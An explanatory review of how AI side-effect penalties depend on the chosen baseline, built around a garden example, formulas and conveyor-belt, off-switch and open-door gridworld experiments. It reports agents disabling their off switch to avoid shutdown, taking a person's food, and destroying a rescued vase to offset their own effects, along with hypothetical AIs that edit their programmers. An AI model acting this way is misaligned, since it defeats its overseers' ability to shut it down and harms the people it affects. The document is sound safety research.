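# Choosing the baseline against which an AI measures the harm it caused

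## What a baseline is and why the choice changes the verdict

A baseline for measuring harm is the state or history of the world that we compare with what actually happened. Harming a person or a garden means leaving them worse off, but "worse off" needs a comparison, which could be with how they were before, how they would have been, or how they should have been. Engineers who want an AI to avoid doing damage have to specify that comparison in advance, while owners and courts have to make one after the damage is done.

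In conversation, people usually leave the baseline unstated because the context supplies it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare asking whether an action was harmful to asking whether a medical treatment was effective. They argue that the question has no general answer until someone specifies the alternative, such as no treatment or a different treatment. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, makes a similar point about private law, where anyone can observe what happened after a wrong but lawyers have to construct what would have happened without it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin dissents, identifying harm with certain bad conditions regardless of what came before them. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, objects that this ignores whether someone was made worse off. That objection matters for an AI because a list of bad conditions doesn't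 establish which of them the AI brought about.

Four baselines come up again and again:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done everything up to its last action, and then nothing.
- The expected-conduct baseline is the world as it would be had the agent acted as duty, custom or a reasonable observer would expect.

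### One garden, four verdicts

Suppose an AI system takes charge of a garden worth 100 points to its owner, and then a drought comes. If the AI had never acted, the garden's value would have fallen to 60. Because the AI waters the garden, the value falls only to 90, but the AI's last action crushes a flower bed and lowers it to 80. A competent gardener would have left the garden at 95 in the same drought.

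| Baseline | Garden's value in the comparison | Verdict on a garden now worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | Loss of 20 |
| Inaction | 60 | Gain of 20 |
| Stepwise inaction | 90 | Loss of 10 |
| Expected conduct | 95 | Loss of 15 |

On the same facts, the AI either destroyed a fifth of the garden or left it a third more valuable than it would have been, depending on the baseline. The verdicts differ because each comparison includes different events. Comparing with the start includes the drought, the watering and the crushed bed. The inaction baseline already contains the drought, so only the watering and the crushing remain. The stepwise inaction baseline also contains the watering, which leaves only the crushing. Compared with the competent gardener, the AI lost 10 by crushing the bed and another 5 because its watering was not quite good enough.

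The baselines also differ in how much guessing they require. The starting state requires none, since the owner could have photographed the garden on the first day. The figure of 90 requires only a look at the garden just before the last action and a forecast of one moment in which the AI does nothing. The 60 requires an estimate of what a whole drought would have done to an untended garden, and the 95 also requires an opinion about gardeners. A baseline that seems fair is of limited use if nobody can work out what it contains. Accordingly, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a model for predicting effects as a separate requirement, alongside the "default world" and the measure of impact.

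### How the question reached machine learning

The problem descends from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 when they asked how to specify everything that an action does not change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the designer of an AI agent faces the same endless list, because specifying everything the agent should leave alone is harder than telling it what to do.

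*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of the difficulty. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for knocking it over, but would then need more penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and so on. Penalising change in general seems more promising, but then the designer needs a baseline against which to measure change.

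They considered several baselines. They called measuring distance from the initial state "very naive", because the agent would then resist every change, including natural ones and those that other agents make. A better candidate was the future that would follow if the robot behaved passively, for instance by standing still. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive, so they also suggested comparing with a policy that designers already know to be safe, even if it does the job poorly. These three candidates are rough versions of the starting-state, inaction and expected-conduct baselines.

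In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a more radical form of inaction as the baseline, a world in which the AI is never successfully switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has low impact if the world in which the signal arrives is similar enough to the world in which it doesn't.

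An AI that never starts is different from one that sits idle. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) observes that the mere presence of an agent can affect its surroundings. Its absence also has effects, and Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that people whose AI failed to start would probably just try again. The garden's owner might have bought a hose, so the figure of 60 holds only if nobody else tries to save the plants. Anyone using an "inaction" baseline must therefore also choose how far to let other people react, which the term doesn't make clear.

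### The baselines and the penalty in symbols

Most later work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and it receives a number called the reward, $r(s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One available action is the no-op, which does nothing for one time step.

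Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write $s'_t$ for the baseline state at step $t$. The starting-state baseline is $s'_t = s_0$. The inaction baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, where the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state reached if the agent takes its own actions up to step $t-1$ and then a single no-op. The expected-conduct baseline needs a default policy, $\pi'$, and is the state $s_t^{\pi'}$ that the world would have reached if the agent had followed that policy. Formally, inaction is the special case in which $\pi'$ always picks the no-op.

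Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They note that each choice of baseline carries an assumption about how the world comes to suit the people in it. Comparing the world with its starting state assumes that people had already arranged things as they wanted. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start would have brought about what people wanted. Stepwise inaction allows people and processes to keep readjusting to what the agent does.

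Researchers disagree about which policy $\pi'$ should be. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or competent. If doing nothing ends badly, they argue, the agent did not cause that outcome, and the baseline is meant to filter such outcomes out. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already acknowledged a version of this problem in their 2018 paper. On a winding road, the no-op always leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty because the coffee would have spilled anyway. For an agent already at the wheel, Lindner and colleagues have the stronger argument, because stopping is itself dangerous. But someone has to write the safe policy, which they admit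 takes expert time and is not always feasible.

Once there is a baseline, the designer subtracts a side-effect penalty from the reward. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward. $\beta$ must be low enough to permit necessary damage. An agent that makes an omelette must break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty for the eggs. But an agent that crosses a room saves only a moment by walking through a vase, so the penalty should exceed that gain. Krakovna and colleagues found a workable $\beta$ by trying values from 0.1 to 300. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed weight with one that the system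 recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

The deviation measure is a separate choice from the baseline, and the two are easy to run together. Relative reachability counts lost options. Let $R(x; y)$ stand for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$: 1 if it is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in the usual version something in between that shrinks with the number of steps. Then

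$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. In words: for every state, ask how much harder it is to reach from here than from the baseline, ignore any that have become easier, and take the average. Suppose a room has ten possible states, all of them fully reachable from the baseline. If breaking a vase puts four out of reach for good and leaves the other six as they were, the penalty is 0.4. A cruder measure, which asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum of 1 for one broken vase and also for a hundred.

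Attainable utility replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of goals, each with its own reward function:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve for goal $r$ starting from state $s$. The goals need not be sensible. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent careful in one of their small test worlds. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize an agent for avoiding its own shutdown, because the agent loses no options by doing so.

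The garden example shows why the two choices need separate names. If we simplify $d$ to the difference in the garden's value and count only losses, the penalties under the starting-state, inaction, stepwise inaction and expected-conduct baselines are 20, 0, 10 and 15. If we keep the same baselines but count every change, the inaction penalty rises to 20 and the other three stay the same. This penalizes a gain of 20 over the inaction baseline as much as a loss of 20 from the starting state.

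### Training, judging and compensating

People can use a baseline to train an agent, to judge an act afterwards, or to set compensation, and there is no reason to expect one baseline to suit all three purposes.

In training, the size of the penalty matters less than how it differs between the agent's options. At its last step, the AI gardener could either crush the bed or hold still, which would leave the garden at 90. Crushing the bed raises the penalty by 10 under the starting-state baseline (from 10 to 20), stepwise inaction (from 0 to 10) and expected conduct (from 5 to 15). These three baselines therefore produce different measures of the harm the AI did but the same incentive to spare the bed.

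The inaction baseline gives a different result from the others. If only losses count, the penalty is zero whether or not the AI crushes the bed, and the AI could do 30 points of damage before incurring any penalty. If every change counts, crushing the bed lowers the penalty from 30 to 20, because it brings the garden closer to the state the drought would have left it in. Researchers call this offsetting, which means undoing one's own earlier effects to return to the baseline, whether or not anyone wants that. The starting-state baseline has a different fault, called interference, in which the agent prevents changes it did not cause, only to keep the penalty low. The garden's owner is glad that the AI fights the drought, but the same incentive would lead it to prevent changes that people want.

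Training also requires computing the baseline repeatedly, for actions the agent has not yet taken. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues did this with a perfect simulator of a toy world. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined outside such worlds.

Someone judging a finished act knows its outcome, which the designer could not know in advance. Richens and colleagues distinguish how much harm an action did, given the outcome, from how much harm to expect from it beforehand. Their examples also show how duty affects the choice of baseline. A doctor fails to give a treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies. A passer-by with no duty of care also leaves a patient untreated, and that patient dies too. The natural baseline for the doctor is treatment, so the expected harm is above zero. For the passer-by it is no treatment, which is what happened, so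 the harm is zero, even if one thinks badly of the passer-by. An inaction baseline gives the same result for both because neither of them acted.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm in a way that allows for such disputes. Roughly, an event causes harm when it causes a person's utility (how well things go for them) to fall below a default utility, and people may disagree about the default. They imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy belong in the comparison. More evidence about the scan would not settle this disagreement, because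 it is about which default to use.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that, for agents built on language models, researchers have raised the side-effects question mostly when evaluating systems and less often when training them. Even in evaluation, it matters what the baseline measures. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baselines of the side-effects literature, which measure how much an agent changed, from reference values for how well it performed. The competent gardener's 95 looks much more like a reference value for performance. An AI could match it and still have changed the garden a great deal.

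Compensation can call for another comparison, even when the same person is judging the same event. Perry holds that harm is a worsening over time, so something must have caused an interest of the victim's to fall below its earlier level. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) also defends a historical baseline. But for damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs, Perry thinks courts should often ask where the victim would have been without the wrong. He sees no inconsistency, because whether harm occurred and who should pay how much are separate questions.

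Perry also discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. The patient is better off than before, and presumably better off than with no treatment, so the complaint makes sense only in comparison with what the doctor had a duty to do. The garden's owner is in much the same position, 20 better off than without the AI and 15 worse off than with a competent gardener.

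By Teng's account, tort damages aim to put the claimant where they would have been without the wrong, and contract damages where they would have been had the other side performed. If the wrong is the crushed bed, the garden would have stood at 90 and the owner's loss is 10. If the seller promised the work of a competent gardener, it would have stood at 95 and the loss is 15. *Damages for Privileged Harm* (Yelderman, 2020) adds that the calculation has to consider harm the defendant could have caused without being liable. Suppose the owner had agreed that the AI might trample up to 4 points' worth of plants while working. The AI could then have rightfully left the garden at 86, and the owner's claim for the crushed bed might come to only 6.

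## Two conveyor-belt tests of the starting-state and inaction baselines

Interference and offsetting began as thought experiments. *Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes an AI asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI cures cancer, then takes steps to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. In another example, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as it can to how it would have been had the AI done nothing.

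From examples like these, we can't tell whether the trouble with a side-effect penalty comes from the baseline, the deviation measure, or the combination. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to separate them with gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares in which anyone can see what the agent did and what it should have done. They revised the paper in 2019 and retitled it *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

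### One belt and two objects

Both tests take place beside a conveyor belt, which carries an object one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. The agent can push the object off the belt by stepping into its square. In the Sushi test, the object is a dish on its way to a diner at the end of the belt, and the agent has no instructions about it. In the Vase test, the object is a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, which earns the agent a reward of 50.

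In the 2018 version, the two worlds differed only in that reward, but they call for opposite behaviour. The agent should let the diner get the sushi but keep the vase from breaking. In both worlds, an irreversible event that the agent did not start is about to happen, and the agent should prevent it only if that is its task.

A third world, Box, is a control. Nothing moves there unless the agent moves it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical and any failure must come from the deviation measure. The agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and pushing it into a corner saves two moves but leaves it permanently stuck. A penalty for losing the ability to return to the start doesn't prevent this. Once the box has moved in any direction, the agent can't get both itself and the box back to where they were, so the penalty is already at its maximum and pushing the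 box into the corner doesn't increase it. Relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach, led the agent to take the longer route for any penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2.

In the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines more systematically. They combined each of three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with each of three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a cruder measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline state itself. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries by trial and error. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, or runs through the world, and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. They also tuned $\beta$ so that a penalty would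 not fail merely because they had weighted it badly.

Performance was scaled so that the unsafe behaviour scored 0 and the best behaviour scored 1. The agent never observes this score, which stands for what the designer really wants.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away under relative reachability and attainable utility; leaves it under unreachability | Saves the vase |
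| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back under the discounted measures |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase |

"Discounted" here means that a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. Each step multiplies its reachability by a discount factor $\gamma$, which was 0.99 in these tests. In an undiscounted measure, $\gamma$ is 1, so the number of steps makes no difference.

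### Taking the sushi away

With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 on the Sushi test. At the start, the agent can reach many states in which the sushi is uneaten. Once the diner eats it, the agent can never reach those states again. If they make up half of all states, the deviation under relative reachability is 0.5 at every remaining step, and the agent is penalized for a meal it didn't cause. If it takes the dish off the belt first, it can still reach those states and avoids almost all of the penalty. Attainable utility has the same effect, because some of the goals in its set will depend on the sushi and the agent can't achieve them after the meal.

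A penalty meant to stop an agent from doing damage led it to take a person's food away. Adjusting $\beta$ couldn't have helped in the 2018 version, because the agent had nothing else to earn in the Sushi world, so even a tiny penalty determined its behavior. The revision added a rewarded goal away from the belt. The fastest route to that goal leaves the sushi alone, so an agent has to go out of its way to take the dish.

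The agent using unreachability with the starting-state baseline left the sushi alone, but only by accident. It can never get back to the exact starting state in this world, so the penalty is at its maximum at every step. This constant penalty gives the agent a reason to hurry regardless of the sushi, and the quickest route happens not to touch it. In the 2018 version, which had no goal to hurry towards, an agent with a very similar penalty, based on how easily it could return to the start, took the sushi.

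Turner and colleagues found the same fault using their own code and a different scene, in which a pallet moves towards a person. They started with a form of attainable utility that passed all five of their tests and changed one design choice at a time. Only the version with the starting-state baseline made the agent stop the pallet. They also point out that very small changes can trigger the problem, since even the moving hands of a clock depart from the starting state.

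None of this matters in a world like Box, where the agent is the only source of change. A designer could reasonably use the starting-state baseline for a robot in a sealed room, but probably not for one in a restaurant.

### Putting the vase back

The starting-state baseline gives the agent an incentive to keep things as they were. This is why it fails on the Sushi test but works well on the Vase test, where the agent's task is to keep things as they were.

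The inaction baseline passes the sushi test but fails the vase test. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. The vase would also have broken, so the agent's effects are measured against a world where it is broken. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks.

Tuning the penalty doesn't solve this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent loses $x$ points for every step in which its vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken, and 15 such steps remain after the rescue. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks after three of those steps.

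| What the agent does | Total | With $x = 2$ | With $x = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase and leaves it safe | $50 - 15x$ | 20 | −250 |
| Saves the vase and puts it back | $50 - 3x$ | 44 | −10 |
| Never touches the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does best by saving the vase and then destroying it if the penalty is low, and by ignoring the vase if the penalty is high. Leaving the vase safe is never the best option, because once the agent has collected its 50 points, it is penalized for every further step that the vase stays whole.

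Krakovna and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2018. They tested a penalty, in the spirit of Armstrong and Levinstein's work, that added up the differences in position between the actual world and the inaction baseline. The vase broke in both cases, because the agent saved it and then put it back on the belt when the penalty's weight was below a certain threshold, and left it alone when the weight was higher.

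With the same inaction baseline, an agent penalized using relative reachability did save the vase, provided that the penalty was undiscounted and counted only losses. After the rescue, the vase is whole and off the belt. The agent could still put it back and let it break, so it can reach every state it could have reached from the baseline. Because it has lost no options, it incurs no penalty and has no reason to offset the rescue.

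Both conditions are necessary. With discounting, the broken-vase state becomes less reachable because breaking the vase would now take some time. If it took four steps, that state would have a reachability of $0.99^4$, or about 0.96, compared with 1 from the baseline. The shortfall of 0.04 is small, but the agent is penalized for it at every step and gains nothing more by keeping the vase. In 2018, the researchers warned that discounting could bring the offsetting back in long episodes, and it did in the revised experiments. Counting gains as well as losses also causes offsetting, even without discounting, because the agent can now reach states with a whole vase that it could not reach from the baseline, and this counts as a deviation.

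The undiscounted measure stopped the agent from destroying the vase, but it doesn't penalize the agent for changes it could still reverse. In a small share of episodes in the 2018 Sushi test, the agent blundered into the belt at the start, knocked the sushi off, and left it there. The measure gave the agent no reason to put the sushi back, because the agent still could have done so and had therefore lost no options.

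### The off switch

The choice between counting losses and counting every change matters even more when people may want to turn the agent off. Turner and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It can't reach its goal before then, so the best outcome is for it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in this world. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when these measures counted only losses. An agent loses hardly any options by avoiding shutdown, so the penalty didn't deter it. When the same measures counted every change, the options the agent gained by staying on counted as a large deviation, and it left the switch alone.

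With the inaction baseline, a relative reachability agent saves the vase only if its penalty ignores gains, and accepts shutdown only if its penalty counts them. None of the versions the researchers tried passed both tests. Turner and colleagues got matching results. Their attainable-utility agent with the inaction baseline, which counted every change, accepted shutdown but put the vase back. Their version of relative reachability, which used discounting and counted only losses, failed both tests.

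The starting-state baseline passed the off-switch test in Krakovna's experiments but failed it in Turner's. Turner and colleagues attribute their result to how the agent estimates what it could achieve. At the start, the agent could disable the switch if some goal required it, so its estimate already includes that option, and actually disabling the switch seems to change very little. They illustrate the problem with a goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points, while waiting one step and then disabling the switch is worth 249. Disabling the switch now is compared with having the option to do so next step, so the penalty is only 1, even though the real alternative is shutdown.

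Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't fix the starting-state baseline either. In Turner's experiments, the agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1, and at those weights it never reached its goal in any of the worlds.

### Defining an incentive to interfere

In the 2018 paper, interference was an intuitive idea illustrated with an example. Krakovna and colleagues formally defined it in their 2020 paper, where they also proposed a new way of discouraging side effects.

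They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't later put flowers in it. The designer therefore gives the agent an extra reward, called an auxiliary reward, for remaining able to carry out tasks that it might receive in future:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i) \, V_i(s)$$

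Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that the agent is given that task. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal. $V_i(s)$ measures how well the agent can do the task from its current state $s$. It equals $\gamma^n$ if the goal is $n$ steps away and 0 if the agent can never reach it. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before then, as if each step had a small chance of being the last.

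This works well for vases, but in the Sushi world it gives the agent a reason to take the diner's food. Some of the possible future tasks involve uneaten sushi, and the agent can't do them if someone eats it.

To define interference, the researchers set the reward for the current task to zero, so that only the auxiliary reward counts. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total discounted auxiliary reward that the agent then expects from following policy $\pi$ from the start, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy $\pi$ for which

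$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the baseline. If it can gain something, the auxiliary reward is giving it a reason to interfere.

The definition depends on why the agent acts, not on whether anyone would object to the result. An auxiliary reward that led an idle robot to snatch food from a choking diner would therefore also create an interference incentive. Whether that is a fault in the definition depends on the baseline policy. If the robot is expected to help people who choke, a designer could write that into $\pi'$, and the rescue would no longer depart from it.

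The paper's own example has only two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Action $b$ keeps the world in $x_0$, while action $a$ moves it permanently to $x_1$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$. For instance, $x_0$ could be the world before a diner eats the sushi and $x_1$ the world after, so that $a$ means letting the diner eat and $b$ means holding on to the dish.

There are two possible future tasks, one for each state. From $x_0$, the agent can do both. It is already at $x_0$, which gives a value of 1, and it can get to $x_1$ in one step, which gives a value of $\gamma$. From $x_1$, it can do only the task of being at $x_1$. Both policies earn the same auxiliary reward at the first step, when the world is still in $x_0$. After that, their totals are

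$$\text{baseline: } \gamma\beta F(1) \qquad \text{staying in } x_0\text{: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

Staying earns more whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the designer would have to consider the after-meal task at least 100 times as likely as the uneaten-sushi task to remove the incentive. If the tasks are equally likely, the agent takes the sushi.

### Limiting the credit to what the baseline allows

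The fix is to stop rewarding the agent for abilities that it would not have had under the baseline policy $\pi'$. The method tracks both the agent's actual state $s$ and the state $s'$ that the world would now be in if the agent had followed $\pi'$ from the beginning. Two imagined agents then start the same future task, one from $s$ and the other from $s'$. If one reaches the goal first, it waits for the other, and the real agent earns credit only when both have arrived.

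If the trip takes $n$ steps from $s$ and $n'$ steps from $s'$, the credit is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, that is

$$V_i(s, s') = \min\big(V_i(s), V_i(s')\big)$$

This removes the incentive in the two-state example. The baseline world is in $x_1$ from the second step onwards, and $x_0$ is unreachable from there. The agent therefore gets no credit for the uneaten-sushi task, even if it has kept the sushi. For the after-meal task, it gets a credit of 1 per step if it has let the diner eat, but only $\gamma$ if it is still holding the dish, so it now does slightly worse by taking the sushi.

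The general proof is that, for any future task, the agent's credit of $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ can't be larger than $\gamma^{n'}$, the credit it would get by following the baseline. No policy can therefore beat the baseline at any step or in total. In deterministic worlds, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with losses only, which explains why the agent left the sushi alone when it used that measure with the inaction baseline.

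Krakovna and colleagues tested the repair, which adds a baseline policy, in the version of the Sushi world that has a goal. The agent interfered once per episode without the policy and never interfered with it. They also tried a neural network that estimated how achievable the future tasks were, because exact calculation ran out of memory in their largest world. With the network, adding the baseline policy cut the average in the Sushi world from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. In the four other worlds, which tested for side effects, the averages were the same with and without the policy.

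The agents in these experiments didn't need a perfect model of inaction. They estimated the baseline from what happened when they took the no-op action, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where they had not yet tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact baseline. This is encouraging, but the effects of inaction are much easier to learn in a small grid than in a real restaurant.

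### Where the proof stops

The proof depends on the world being deterministic. In the researchers' example, an agent does nothing in a room with a vase, and a person walks in and knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it must compare what happened with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Averaging over all occasions gives a baseline in which the vase is 90% intact, which is too high when the person was going to knock it over and too low otherwise.

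In a simulation, one could fix the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, and compare two runs that differ only in what the agent did. The researchers would refine their definition of interference this way, but they were unsure how anyone could implement it outside a simulation.

The proof also covers only an agent with no task. Once the agent does something useful, people will respond in ways that are not in the inaction baseline. An agent that passes the Sushi test by letting the diner eat might still try to stop people from celebrating after it cures cancer. Another example, from Arbital, is an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it never acted on their instructions. The Sushi test can't detect this kind of interference under an inaction baseline because the diner behaves the same way whatever the agent does.

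### Paying for the result

The future-tasks method runs its baseline policy from the beginning of the episode, so it removes interference but keeps the incentive to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues proposed countering that incentive through the task reward. In the Vase test, the agent earns its reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it instead earned 1 point for every step in which the vase was intact, it would stop earning points if it destroyed the vase. They thought it reasonable to rely on the designer for this, since the designer only has to specify the task, not list everything the agent should leave alone. They also wanted to keep some offsetting, because an agent should sometimes clean up after itself.

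Lindner and colleagues agree about where the problem comes from. Designers usually reward some sign that the task is complete, although the reason for doing the task lies in its consequences. Any consequence that they forget to reward is worth nothing to the agent, and if it differs from the baseline, the agent has a reason to undo it. But they raise three objections to the proposed solution:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of any damage that comes with it.
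- Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit along the way.
- An agent that continues to earn points after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection is especially troubling given the results of the off-switch test. If a designer keeps the agent from breaking the vase by rewarding it for standing guard, the agent has a reason to keep standing there. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem of undesirable offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for undesirable offsetting, but it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting.

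The proposal seems workable for a vase, where one fact captures the whole point of the task. It is harder to see how it would work for curing cancer. People would notice that they were well, hospitals would lose income and the population would grow, and the designer would have to protect each of these consequences from being offset. The designer could instead exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but Arbital gives a counterexample in which an AI has to paint all cars pink and does it with microscopic machines that copy themselves. People noticing that their cars are pink is a consequence of completing the task, but so is the spread of the machines beyond the cars. To allow the first and forbid the second, the designer has to judge which consequences are bad, and penalising impact was meant to avoid that judgement.

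A different comparison might avoid some of these problems. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. A human asked to rescue a vase would presumably not put it back on the belt. But Kosoy proposed this as a standard for how well an agent performs, and it would need further work to measure what the agent disturbed.

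### Undoing changes that people rely on

In the Vase test, the agent puts the vase back within a few steps, before anyone has had time to use it, but real agents may operate for years. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent under the inaction baseline has an incentive to reverse its past actions as far as possible, regardless of the harm this causes. The agent could have taken those actions before it had a side-effect penalty, or because their reward outweighed the penalty.

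Naiff and Goel are not very worried about offsetting over short periods, even when it is unwanted. They worry more about the AI undoing old changes, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose the AI gardener dug a pond in its first year, and the neighbours later planted vegetables that they water from it. The inaction baseline has no pond, so the AI can lower its penalty by filling it in, even though the neighbours would lose their crop.

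## An open door as a test of comparing each step with doing nothing

Under the inaction baseline, the agent that rescues the vase from the conveyor belt is penalized at every later step for a change it made only once. Turner and colleagues addressed this with their stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent's earlier actions count as part of the situation, so it is penalized only for the difference its latest action makes.

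This removes the incentive to put the vase back. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt at the same time as it receives the reward. At the next step, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so there is no penalty for leaving it alone. The agent also can't lower its penalty by taking the diner's sushi, because doing nothing always gives a penalty of zero, whatever is happening around it.

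### Forecasting the fall of a vase

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline covers only what an action changes within one step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is still falling and unbroken. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has moved on to another action, and skipping that one wouldn't have saved the vase. The baseline therefore also includes the broken vase, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

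The usual fix is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The agent predicts this from the state after its action and from the state it would be in if it had skipped that action. The vase breaks in the first prediction but not in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

There is more than one way to compare the two predictions. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment, the ninth step of an episode that lasted at most 20, which misses anything that happens afterwards. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step, giving less weight to later ones. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for some goal $x$, its rollout value is

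$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing after step $t$. The deviation measure then compares the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state.

Suppose $V_x$ is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks $k$ steps after the drop, the two rollout values differ by $\gamma^k$, so slower damage gets a smaller penalty, but never zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps and 0.61 for one that breaks after 50.

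Whether the agent accepts shutdown also depends on forecasting. In the off-switch world, comparing only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. A rollout compares an agent that is running with one that has shut down, which raises the penalty to as much as 250 with Turner's discount factor of 0.996. Without rollouts, Turner's stepwise agent disabled the switch at any penalty weight low enough for it to finish its tasks. It accepted shutdown when rollouts were added, and also passed the other four tests.

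Lindner and colleagues object that in an inaction rollout, the agent can start things but never finish them. If the agent jumps, the forecast has it do nothing from then on, so it can't prepare to land. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the agent's actual one.

### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues devised another example in 2020 to show what inaction rollouts miss. An agent in a house must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

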